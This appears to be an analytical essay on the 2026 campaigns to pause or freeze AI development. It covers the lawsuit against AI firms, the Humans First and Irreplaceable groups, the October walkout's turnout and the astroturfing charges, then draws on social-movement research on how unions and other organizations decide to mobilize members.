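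The group's press release described the heads of the AI companies as the people calling for a pause. Dario Amodei had actually asked for a slower pace and had rejected the marchers' demand. The mistake matters because an organization that exists to oppose the companies will hesitate to ask for a pause if it sounds like something they want. Greer dismissed the idea that industry leaders were best placed to write AI policy as "horseshit".

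In 2025 Fight for the Future asked its supporters to spend five minutes phoning their senators to oppose an "AI regulation moratorium" in the federal budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The September statement included no comparable request.

Ekō, an international group that runs online campaigns against large companies, asked the public to sign the Declaration. On its page *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), Ekō told them that AI was "reshaping every issue we care about". It adopted the issue because AI fits everything it already works on, from privacy to energy bills. But collecting signatures is what Hahrie Han calls mobilizing rather than organizing.

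Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, shares Greer's distrust of the companies but drew a different conclusion. It responded to their warnings by arguing that a threat serious enough for urgent government action must also be serious enough for binding rules on the companies creating it. By mid-November it had sued, together with the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. The suit asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

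The lawsuit gives the pause campaign something like the legal basis that the campaign against killer robots had from the start. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who filed the complaint, argues that companies create a public nuisance if they knowingly develop systems that pose catastrophic risks, and that the law already forbids them to release products they know to be unsafe. The complaint uses executives' own warnings as evidence. Because the legal theory is so new, a judge may well refuse to halt an entire industry's research. But consumer lawyers know how to argue about unsafe products, and they can do so without first settling whether AI could cause human extinction. Brooke Istook, chief executive of the Heat Initiative, justified the freeze mainly by the harm that chatbots and AI-generated images had already done to children.

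The Alliance for Secure AI changed its position most. In September its head, Brendan Steinhauser, declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban and asked for a more measured approach. Two months later the Alliance asked a judge to stop new models until guardrails were in place. Steinhauser may have seen a temporary court order as more measured than a permanent ban with prison sentences.

Public Citizen, the most established of the four plaintiffs, claims 500,000 "members and supporters" in an unrelated press release, *Blanche Is (Still) Unfit to Be Named Attorney General*. That figure doesn't separate people who pay dues from people who read its e-mails, and it is not clear how many have ever met one another. Several national advocacy groups backed the October walkout, but Public Citizen's lawyers can pursue this case whether or not any of its supporters protest.

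## Humans First, Irreplaceable and the October 2026 walkout

One of Public Citizen's partners in the lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, did favor street protest. It is part of Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026 and called the walkout of 20 October. An earlier group, Humans First, was holding meetings by March and organized a day of protests in July. Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both groups used money and professional organizers to try to build the base of supporters that unions and churches had not supplied.

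People in the field knew they needed a broader base. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described the crowd at the March protest in San Francisco as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white", and argued that broadening the base might be the only way for AI safety campaigners to get what they want.

### How Humans First became a conservative group

In March 2026, about 75 people came to an auditorium at St. Michael's Church in Manhattan to hear from Humans First, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The organizers had advertised the meeting online, so the church seems to have provided the room but not the audience. The group had hired people from the left and the right. Jeremy Ornstein had organized for the Sunrise Movement, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine, had helped organize events for Kamala Harris. Amy Kremer had co-founded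 Women for Trump, and Joe Allen had covered AI for Steve Bannon's podcast.

The audience was less politically balanced than the staff. Spitfire News, reporting from a Humans First church meeting, thought the crowd leaned liberal. All three speakers came from left-wing organizing, while Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. The speakers mainly asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors, which would not have paused AI development.

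Ornstein told NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First and lent it start-up money, which the group would repay after raising donations from individuals. The size of the loan does not seem to be public. Some of the center's employees were also the group's first staff, according to incorporation records that Fox News Digital reviewed and Townhall (2026), a conservative site, summarized.

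The left-right version lasted about a month longer. In April, Humans First announced that it would become a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer, a former Tea Party leader. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said the original plan was "a great idea" in theory, but left and right used different language and worked in completely different ways. The progressive staff would leave to start their own organization.

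Kremer's first large project was a letter in May from more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it called for mandatory testing and government approval of powerful models, which would let companies keep training them. The group's new identity did not obviously bring it influence. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), an unnamed source said that nobody at Humans First had any access or influence in the White House. The source may have wanted to play the group down, but Trump's AI policy shows little sign of its influence.

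### The protests of 18 July

Humans First drew on opposition to data centers that was already organized in many towns. On the eve of its National Day of Action, The Straits Times' *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows* (2026) reported at least 125 planned protests, including 16 in Texas and 11 in Georgia. In a June poll, only 14% of Americans said they would support an AI data center in their own community. The local organizers included a first-time activist in Texas who called herself a "political nomad" and a left-leaning man in the California desert worried about water from the Colorado River.

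Attendance is much less certain than the number of sites. In The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, the writer Virginia Heffernan reports finding dozens of people chanting in heavy rain and wildfire smoke in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Fox's reporters reviewed footage from five protests in states including California, Georgia and Missouri, which showed sparse crowds. Heffernan sympathized with the protesters and Fox's reporters did not, but both accounts point to small gatherings, so the typical protest was probably small. Still, 125 protests of 40 people would total 5,000, more than all the known pause marches of 2026 combined.

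The protesters were not asking for a pause. Kremer and some local organizers did not even support a moratorium on data centers. They wanted open decisions, protection for water and health, and benefits such as union jobs.

Fox reported that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party organized one of the protests. Townhall treated this as proof that the group's conservatism was a lie. It also means that an established local organization brought its own people to a protest that a Trump ally had called, something the pause groups had rarely managed.

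Humans First continued to focus on data centers afterward. Its bus traveled more than 8,000 miles in five weeks, made more than 35 stops and finished outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The group's 13-point charter emphasized local control over where companies build. One adviser said the group was not against AI itself.

### Irreplaceable's founders, money and plan

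The departing progressives probably formed Irreplaceable, since Ornstein became one of its strategists, but neither group seems to have confirmed this. Irreplaceable's founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, co-founded 350.org, which spread the campus divestment campaign, so he had experience with the kind of student movement that AI safety clubs had never tried to build.

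*Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a critical article in the cryptocurrency outlet Protos, describes Irreplaceable's ties to the Center for AI Safety. *The Atlantic* had reported that Ornstein worked for both organizations at the same time. In August, the founder of an AI safety fellowship introduced him as an Irreplaceable strategist and said the group originated from the center.

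Irreplaceable has an Education Fund and an Action Fund, and neither has disclosed its donors. Its website asks the public for donations through ActBlue, a payment service for Democratic and progressive causes. American law lets such nonprofits keep donors' names private, and tax returns for 2026 will not appear before 2027, so outsiders may not know for a long time how much of the money came from large donors.

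The group had enough money to hire people. It advertised for campus organizers at $2,000 a week, each responsible for about a dozen colleges, and aimed for walkouts at more than 100. Covering that many would take eight or nine organizers and about $17,000 a week, roughly three times what PauseAI Global said it needed for its entire operation. It is unclear how many organizers the group hired.

Irreplaceable sums up its aims as a say in how people use AI, a stake in the economy it creates, and a slowdown. By "slowdown" it means preventing systems that pose existential risks. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* gives each year a task:

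- In 2026, turn anger about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and children's use of AI into a base of millions of people.
- In 2027, bring workers, parents, nurses and faith leaders together with labor, consumer, child safety and climate organizations to write a federal agenda.
- In 2028, press every candidate to endorse the say, the stake and the slowdown.
- In 2029, push a new president and Congress to pass legislation in their first hundred days.
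- By 1 January 2030, have binding rules in force, including a legal barrier to AI that endangers humanity.

The group's first two steps were to gather millions of individuals and then approach organizations. That order is odd in light of Oberschall's theory of bloc recruitment, in which organizations bring in the people. The timetable is also slow for anyone who shares the fears of the employees whom Irreplaceable quotes. Alarm over the July breakout and Jacob Coxon's resignation overtook the plan, and by October the group had partners, a date and a sharper demand.

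### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partners six days before the event and presented the 1982 nuclear freeze rally as its model. The partners included National Nurses United, Public Citizen, the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, UltraViolet, Food & Water Watch, Voters of Tomorrow and Stop the AI Race. Organizers demanded a freeze until the public had a say in AI, a share of its economic benefits and protection from catastrophic risks. These conditions are harder to satisfy than those in the Sanders–Casar bill, because it is hard to establish when the public has enough of a say.

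The walkout reached about half as many places as the group had hoped. KQED reported activity across 50 cities and campuses, WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported more than 50 expected locations, and FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* reported more than 50 campuses, based on information from Irreplaceable. TGCOM24's Italian report *Prima "compagno di studi", oggi nemico* made the highest turnout claim, "thousands" of students in 31 states, but gave no source for the number. KQED's count of about two dozen people in San Francisco is the only clear headcount from a walkout site.

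Local coverage by Boston 25 News (2026), Denver7 and others is more useful on what people wanted.

| Place | Local organizers | What people there raised | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, outside OpenAI's office | Irreplaceable, Stop the AI Race | A freeze, the power of big technology companies, water for data centers | About two dozen |
| Boston, State House | Massachusetts AI Action Network | A freeze until there is public oversight, teachers instead of educational technology | "Some students" left class at Northeastern; no count found |
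| Golden, Colorado School of Mines | A student, Genevieve Morrison | Cheating with AI, jobs for programmers, climate | No count found |
| Denver, outside the state utilities regulator | John Henry Williams | A freeze, a statewide moratorium, limits on data centers | No count found |
| Fort Collins, Colorado | Not reported | Not reported | No count found |
| Tallahassee, Florida A&M University | Students with Dream Defenders | AI surveillance, automated rejection of job applicants | No count found |
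| Washington, Howard University | Not reported | Announced as a freeze on AI | No report of the event found |
| Los Angeles and New York | Irreplaceable | Not reported | No count found |

The students and teachers quoted in Boston, Colorado and Tallahassee talked about jobs, schools, surveillance and data centers, and none mentioned AI escaping human control. FOX 5 DC's headline described the demand as a freeze on data centers. A broad demand lets people on each campus protest about what bothers them, much as "We are the 99 percent" did for Occupy. It also makes it hard to tell how many of the protesters would have joined a protest for a halt to training new models.

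### Which partners brought members

Most of the partners would have struggled to bring a group of members to a street corner on a Tuesday. Three of them, Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control and Evitable, were new campaigns about AI. Gen-Z for Change and UltraViolet mostly work online. The list included no churches or conservative groups, and National Nurses United was the only union.

Of the partners, the nurses' union had the most members who could have come, and it had already rallied over hospital software. Its largest affiliate, the California Nurses Association, has its headquarters in Oakland, across the bay from the San Francisco protest. KQED identified speakers from Irreplaceable and Stop the AI Race in the small crowd there, and there seems to be no report of a nurses' contingent anywhere. A weekday walkout was a strange thing to ask of nurses, who can't leave patients in the middle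 of a shift, and it isn't clear that the union asked them to join.

Sunrise should have found it easier to join the walkout, because it has local groups on campuses and students risk only an absence. None of the local reports names a Sunrise group, although student reporters may have noticed groups that television crews missed.

The best evidence that an existing organization brought people comes from Florida A&M, where students organized through Dream Defenders, which was not on the list. In Boston, Matt Bach, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, spoke at the State House. But according to an earlier Boston 25 News report, organizers had scheduled the rally for one to three in the afternoon. Many of the union's members were teaching then, and state law forbids them to strike.

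A few days earlier, Yale's unions had filled a plaza in New Haven with their largest rally since the clerical and technical workers' union began in 1983. Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026) reports that they had been negotiating for 14 months and wanted better pay and benefits, as well as limits on the AI tools Yale was introducing. They were angry at an employer that could meet their demands, and their contract was due to expire in January. AI was only part of the dispute, so the rally is weak evidence about support for a frontier pause. But it suggests that union members will turn out over AI when their own union calls them.

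### The astroturfing charge

In a March essay, Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer who publishes The Dossier, accused Humans First of astroturfing, which means presenting a centrally funded campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. He argued that effective altruists had founded the group to promote AI regulation to conservatives, who would have distrusted the same message from its real backers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared the essay in a post that drew more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called it troubling. When the group split in April, Schachtel wrote that the same donors would now have one organization for each side of politics.

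It is true that the Center for AI Safety set up Humans First, and Schachtel says the center received more than $12 million from Dustin Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving. Calling the group "grassroots" left out much of its history. The Straits Times called Kremer its co-founder, but she says the group had already left the center when she joined.

The replies vary in strength. Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," and pointed to his years of work on AI. The Center for AI Safety said effective altruism should have less influence on AI safety. Kremer said that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years, that Humans First had taken no money from him, and that she was raising funds herself. But in March, when she already worked at Humans First, the group still owed the center its start-up loan. Nobody seems to have reported whether it has repaid the money.

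The group's behavior since April is a better defense than any of these statements. Donors who wanted a front group to spread fear of extinction would hardly have funded a bus tour about zoning and electricity prices, run by a group that opposes data-center moratoriums. Schachtel's evidence shows who paid for the founding, but not that anyone still directs Kremer.

The charge is harder for Irreplaceable to answer, because it calls itself a "people-powered movement" but keeps its donors private. Publishing a list of them would answer much of the criticism. Humans in Control, a partner in the walkout, has at least published a gift policy. When it announced Jon Warnow, another co-founder of 350.org, as its director, it explained that it accepts money from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or top executives (Humans in Control, 2026). A union president would want to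 know who was funding a walkout before asking members to join it.

Critics have since widened the accusation. In October The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* argued that a network of effective altruists had coordinated the public's reaction to the July breakout and Coxon's resignation. Much of its evidence consists of past jobs, political donations and shared funders. These people clearly know one another and plan together, as campaigners do. But the breakout did happen, and two nonprofits' help with the employees' July letter was public when the letter came out.

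Paid organizers and outside donors are also normal in movements that nobody now calls fake. SCLC raised much of its money from northern churches, and a few wealthy people provided most of the Freeze campaign's first budget. In 1962 several foundations, encouraged by the Kennedy administration, began paying for black voter registration in the South, partly hoping that activists would register voters instead of staging protests. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee also had paid staff, though its field secretaries lived on about $10 a week, far less than Irreplaceable's $2,000.

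The Tea Party is the closest comparison. Kremer chaired Tea Party Express, which Republican consultants had set up and which also ran bus tours. Nancy Pelosi called the movement astroturf in 2009. The political scientists Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson studied it and found rich national organizations, as critics had said. But they also found about 1,000 local groups that volunteers ran for themselves, so the critics were wrong to conclude that there was no movement.

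Humans First and Irreplaceable had money and staff before they had members, whereas the civil rights movement and the Freeze campaign received large donations after they had begun to grow. McCarthy and Zald described professional organizations of this kind in the 1970s, with paid leaders, outside funds and few active members. They thought such organizations could be effective at getting laws passed, but it is less clear whether they can bring large numbers of people out to protest.

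### What the low counts can show

In September, Stop the AI Race drew about two dozen people in San Francisco without Irreplaceable or the other partners. In October it had their support, and the crowd was no larger. At a minimum, hiring experienced organizers and assembling a list of partners did not quickly draw a large crowd in the city where the pause groups were strongest.

San Francisco's turnout alone can't establish the national total. If all 50 places had matched it, about 1,200 people would have taken part. An average of 40 would have made 2,000, so the Italian report's "thousands" is plausible. Turnout in San Francisco may also have been unusually low, since activists there had been asking the same people to protest since March. Even on the low estimate, the No Kings protests averaged nearly 2,000 people per event, far more than the walkout.

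The organizers also had little time. Irreplaceable launched less than eight weeks before the walkout, and its campus staff probably had even less time, since students were just returning. Several of the partner youth groups were busy with the congressional elections, which were two weeks after the walkout. By comparison, nobody had voted on a nuclear freeze eight weeks after Randall Forsberg published her call for one in 1980. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026) notes that the march to Central Park came just over two years after her call.

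Another possible explanation is that people who agree with a "Freeze AI" sign may still prefer to spend a Tuesday on other issues. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development. But the pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters that September, even after a sharp rise.

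The counts therefore can't show what happens when an established organization seriously asks its members to come. That would require knowing which partners e-mailed their members, which asked local leaders to recruit, and how many people at each site arrived with a group. If the nurses' union had pressed its Bay Area members to attend and none came, that would count against the organizational explanation. But if the union only let organizers use its logo, the turnout of two dozen people outside OpenAI isn't evidence about nurses.

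One day's turnout may also be the wrong measure for groups that plan to exist until 2030. Humans in Control has paid staff who train volunteers to lead their own teams. It wants to know whether volunteers stay, take responsibility and keep going without close supervision, and says it is too early to tell. It asked its volunteers to give talks on AI risk in their own towns on 14 November. Stop the AI Race, its partner in October, held marches the same day, so the two groups were competing for some of the same people.

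Irreplaceable's own next step was the lawsuit on 12 November, which did not depend on turnout. Aroneanu repeated the "say and a stake" slogan when announcing it, according to Common Dreams. The group had asked people to sign up for the walkout so that it could send them to the nearest site. It should be able to find out how many of them attended later events, but it doesn't seem to have published a figure.

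## What leads an established organization to adopt a demand

Eighteen organizations endorsed the October walkout, but it is still unclear how many asked their members to join it. Joining a coalition and asking members to act are different decisions, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

### Joining a coalition

In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) reviewed research on organizations that pool resources for a shared goal. They identified five conditions that help organizations do this: personal ties between the groups, suitable internal structures, compatible beliefs, an outside threat or opportunity, and enough money and time. Organizations often need two or more.

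Van Dyke and Amos strongly emphasize "bridge builders", people with ties to more than one of the groups. Past collaboration and the connections of just five activists explained which organizations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the Iraq war. In Berlin, feminist organizations never joined a strike by day-care workers because they were busy with other issues and had no one who could make the strikers' case. A nurses' union might ignore a pause campaign for the same reasons.

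Shared beliefs matter less when an alliance is loose. In the late nineteenth century, American farmers, temperance campaigners and a consumers' league all campaigned against adulterated food. The farmers blamed big business in the East, the temperance women thought impure food gave people a taste for alcohol, and the consumers' league thought women had a duty to protect the household. Their different reasons made the coalition broader. Teachers worried about their pupils and engineers worried about rogue AI agents could likewise join a single march, but their differences would matter more if they had to meet every week and agree on leaflets. A formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands had trouble mobilizing people because its members quarreled over strategy and message.

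Organizations join coalitions more readily if they have several causes rather than one. Professional leaders and a clear division of labor also help, because someone then has time to attend meetings. The pause groups have one cause by design, so they are badly placed to bring a union and a church together. A multi-issue group that already works with both would do it better.

Threats can bring together groups that would otherwise stay apart. When opponents of abortion tried to close clinics in Cleveland, chapters of the National Organization for Women that had split along class lines began to cooperate. But a coalition that forms against a threat can dissolve when people think the threat has gone. Many Democrats left the antiwar movement once their party won the White House, although the wars continued. The Democratic victory in Congress in November 2026 could help the pause campaign, because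 organizations have a better chance of winning something, or hurt it, because some of their members have a reason to leave the matter to Congress.

Organizations short of staff time and money tend to avoid coalitions, which require both. A poor group that finds a rich partner may have to change what it asks for. The Ogoni people of Nigeria wanted autonomy, but they put more emphasis on pollution to win over Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. If pause campaigners want unions to join them, they should probably expect a demand that begins with jobs. The walkout's demand already included a share of AI's economic benefits.

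In a comparison of 14 protest events, coalitions drew more people when one organization led the planning and the others concentrated on recruiting. PauseAI has run marches since 2023 and could do the planning, but it would need partners willing to recruit.

Van Dyke and Amos say that researchers know much less about what makes coalitions succeed than about what makes them form. They also found surprisingly few studies of right-wing coalitions, which is a serious gap for a campaign that wants support from both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon.

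### Why some unions act on distant causes

West Coast dockworkers have repeatedly stopped work over matters unrelated to their pay. In the 1930s, members of what became the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) refused to load scrap iron for Japan, which had invaded Manchuria. From 1989 to 1991, the union boycotted coffee from El Salvador, where death squads had killed Jesuit priests.

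*In the Interest of Others* (Ahlquist and Levi, 2013) compares two dockworkers' unions that took up political causes, the West Coast's ILWU and an Australian union, with two American transport unions that discouraged such causes, the Teamsters and the East Coast's International Longshoremen's Association. Dockworkers on both American coasts could hold up trade, so bargaining power alone doesn't explain why only the ILWU did so for political reasons.

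The political scientists Ahlquist and Levi begin their explanation with a union's founders. If the founders have strong political commitments and write rules that make leaders answerable to members, the union can later ask its members for political action, provided its leaders first deliver good wages and conditions. Leaders who do so can collect what Ahlquist and Levi call a rent. The rent was high salaries or tolerance of corruption in the Teamsters and the East Coast union, and support for the leaders' politics in the ILWU and the Australian union.

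Members give "contingent consent" to this political rent. They accept it as long as they receive the benefits they joined for, can hold their leaders to account, and see enough other members doing the same. Over time they may come to believe that their own interests depend on those of people they will never meet, whom Ahlquist and Levi call a "community of fate". To support a pause on this basis, a teacher would have to see people harmed by a future AI system as being in the same position as herself.

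The evidence includes archives, interviews, strike records and maps of where members lived. The strongest part is a survey about trade. Few American blue-collar workers have gained as much from imports as unionized West Coast dockworkers, yet their union opposes trade liberalization. *Provoking Preferences* (Ahlquist, Clayton and Levi, 2014) compares union members with outsiders who had similar characteristics. The results support the idea that belonging to the union changes members' opinions, but matching people on the characteristics in a survey can't rule out that the union attracted people who already differed in some other way.

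Ahlquist tested a more cynical explanation, that a union may stop work over a war to show an employer how disciplined its members are before wage talks begin. In the model from Ahlquist's *Just Imagine What We’ll Do if You Mess with our Families*, a union knows whether it is strong or weak, but the employer doesn't. A strong union can hold a political strike more easily than a weak one, so an employer who sees such a strike should conclude that the union is strong and settle quickly. If unions strike for this reason, political strikes should cluster around the end of a contract.

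Ahlquist tested whether political strikes followed the bargaining calendar, using ILWU stoppages from 1948 to 2008 reported in the union's own newspaper. Under Harry Bridges, the union's radical first president, the calendar made no difference. After he left, the odds of a political strike in a given quarter were nearly nine times higher in a contract year than in other years, though this estimate is very imprecise, with plausible values from under two to almost fifty. Political strikes had no detectable effect in shortening negotiations or preventing ordinary strikes. The calendar therefore explains some of the timing, but the strikes under Bridges seem to have been motivated by conviction.

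Cole (2014), a historian who had interviewed many ILWU activists, disagreed with the book. In *John S. Ahlquist and Margaret Levi. In the Interest of Others*, Cole argued that ordinary members, not elected leaders, often started the political actions. After the Soweto uprising in South Africa, members in the San Francisco Bay Area persuaded their local to create a committee on southern Africa, which taught members about apartheid for more than a decade. In 1984 the committee helped to lead an 11-day boycott of South African cargo. The union's representative on a joint committee with employers privately agreed that the boycott breached the contract.

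Cole's objection is good news for pause campaigners, because a union can't change who founded it. If ordinary members can start an action, a few committed people in one local have a chance. But those members worked in a union whose rules and traditions favored them, and Ahlquist and Levi may be right that these came from its founders. The comparison also covers only four unions in two similar countries. Dockworkers could act on their convictions during a shift by refusing to move cargo, while a teacher who supports a pause would have to give up a Saturday to protest.

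### From a member's motion to a crowd

On 1 May 2008 the ILWU shut every port on the West Coast for a shift to protest against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Cole, left-wing activists in the Bay Area local drafted a resolution, which the union's coastwide caucus approved. The activists then persuaded wavering locals to take part, particularly the largest one, in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Contract negotiations began the next month, so some of the wavering locals may have welcomed a chance to show their strength.

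Most organizations would need a similar sequence before they could bring people to a march for an AI pause.

An existing member usually has to propose the demand, although an outside campaigner can draft the text. The member needs to know when the branch meets, how to get an item on the agenda, and what to say when a colleague asks what a pause has to do with their contract. The demand can stall because no member with those skills cares about it, or because the one who does has never thought of raising it at work.

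A local branch can adopt a demand by passing a resolution, and because branch meetings are often small, a dozen people may be enough to pass it. The importance of such a vote is easy to overestimate, because hundreds of members may never learn that it took place. By contrast, voters in a Vermont town meeting knew that their neighbors had backed the nuclear freeze. Amendments can also remove the demand for a pause from a motion on AI. If one member uses AI every day and another fears China, the compromise may be a call for "responsible development", which AI companies also support.

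Local motions compete for time as resolutions at a state or national convention, where a committee may merge several of them. Delegates from other trades have a say, and some of those trades earn money from AI. A clear demand is most likely to become vague at this stage. The wait is also a problem for people who think the danger is only a few years away. The AFT's next regular convention, for example, is due in 2028.

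A demand needs a budget line, because a resolution that commits no money or staff time leaves the work to volunteers. Money shouldn't be the main difficulty for a large union. If a 50-seat coach cost $1,500 for the day, 36 coaches would carry 1,800 people for $54,000, or three cents for each member of the American Federation of Teachers. Staff time is harder to find, because an organizer who spends October filling coaches is not working on a contract or an election.

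Finally, somebody has to ask members to come to a protest on a particular date. A national president can e-mail them in an afternoon. Personal requests work better, but thousands of local officers have to agree to make them, and many may think the cause is too remote or too divisive to risk their standing for.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. Weingarten began near the end, publicly calling for a pause as union president without a vote by members. That saves years, and OnLabor's *How Unions Can Expand Their Members' Community of Fate*, a summary of Ahlquist and Levi's theory, suggests that leaders can propose new political goals once they have secured members' material benefits. But the local officers who would have to ask members to take part had no say in the decision. If they are unconvinced, the union may still need the motions and votes that its president skipped.

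### What today's organizations can still deliver

Americans once belonged to many more organizations that worked this way. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), Theda Skocpol described the fraternal lodges, veterans' groups, women's clubs and temperance societies that flourished from the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth. More than 50 of them had at some point enrolled at least 1% of American men or women. Most had local, state and national levels, so local groups could send proposals up through elected delegates and national leaders could send requests back down. Her best-known example is the American Legion, whose leaders drafted the 1944 law that paid for veterans' education and whose local posts pressed Congress to pass it.

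Skocpol argued that professionally run advocacy groups took over much of this work from the 1960s. They raised money from foundations and by direct mail, and "membership" often came to mean sending a check. She acknowledged that the change had benefits, since many of the old associations had excluded black Americans and kept men and women apart. But an advocacy group with only a mailing list has no local officers who can ask people in person.

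Unions and churches kept more of the old structure than most organizations did, though they have shrunk too.

| | Around 1960 | Early 1980s | Latest figure used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of employees in a union | About 30% | 20.1% (1983) | 10.0% (2025) |
| Number of union members | Not comparable | 17.7 million (1983) | 14.7 million (2025) |
| Share of adults in a church, synagogue or mosque | A little over 70% | Just under 70% (1982) | 47% (2020) |

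The union figures for 1983 and 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), and 1983 is the first year with comparable data. The 1960 figure comes from an older series. CEPR's *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025* notes that the 2025 estimate covers only 11 months, which probably makes little difference. The religious figures are from Gallup polls.

Membership has declined less in absolute numbers than as a share of the population, which matters to organizers who need a large crowd. The share of workers in unions halved between 1983 and 2025, but the number of members fell by only about a sixth because the workforce grew. The adult population grew from about 170 million in 1982 to 258 million in 2020, so religious membership rose from roughly 115 million to 120 million even as its share fell. Many of those members rarely attend, though, and those who never come to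 a service won't hear a protest announced there.

Because a smaller share of people now belong to organizations, a worried person today is much less likely than one in 1960 to belong to something that could take up her worry. Union membership is also now concentrated in the public sector. Only 5.9% of workers in private companies, including the technology industry, are members. But the Nuclear Freeze campaign still won over unions and churches, even though it grew after two decades of the decline that Skocpol describes.

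Organizations' membership claims need some care. The AFL-CIO claims slightly more workers than the government's count of all union members, even though it doesn't include the National Education Association. It must be counting some people differently, perhaps by including retirees, who may be its most useful members for a weekday protest.

### The turnout arithmetic

The size of a crowd that organizations bring is the sum of each one's members multiplied by the share who come:

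T = m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + … + mₙsₙ

Here m is an organization's membership, s is the share of its members who attend, and n is the number of organizations. The table uses the AFT's membership for one large union and adds 500 congregations of 150 people each and 40 student groups of 50. The shares are invented to show how the sum works, and the totals are not forecasts.

| Organizations | Members | Low share | Middle share | High share |
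|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large union | 1,800,000 | 1 in 10,000: 180 | 1 in 1,000: 1,800 | 1 in 100: 18,000 |
| 500 congregations | 75,000 | 1 in 500: 150 | 1 in 50: 1,500 | 1 in 10: 7,500 |
| 40 student groups | 2,000 | 1 in 20: 100 | 1 in 4: 500 | 1 in 2: 1,000 |
| Total | 1,877,000 | 430 | 3,800 | 26,500 |

The union's middle figure is six times the peak attendance of the London march in February 2026. Together, the organizations could produce a crowd anywhere from about the size of that march to more than 60 times as large. A list of endorsements gives the number of members but not the share who would come, which is the part that varies most. In the middle column, the congregations bring almost as many people as a union with 24 times their membership, so a small organization where people know each other can be worth as much effort as a national one.

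The share of members who march depends on how the organization asks them. Suppose local officers of a union with 1.8 million members speak in person to one in ten of them, one in twenty of those agree to come, and half of those who agree turn up. That is 0.25% of the membership, or 4,500 marchers. If the union instead e-mails everyone and one in 5,000 comes, it brings 360.

These totals are also too high for a single city. Teachers in Texas won't travel to a march in New York, where the AFT's affiliate has roughly 200,000 members. If one in a thousand of them marched, that would be 200 people, fewer than marched in London in February. Reaching 2,000 would take one in a hundred. The formula also counts members twice if they belong to a participating church, and it leaves out any husband or friend they bring who belongs to no organization.
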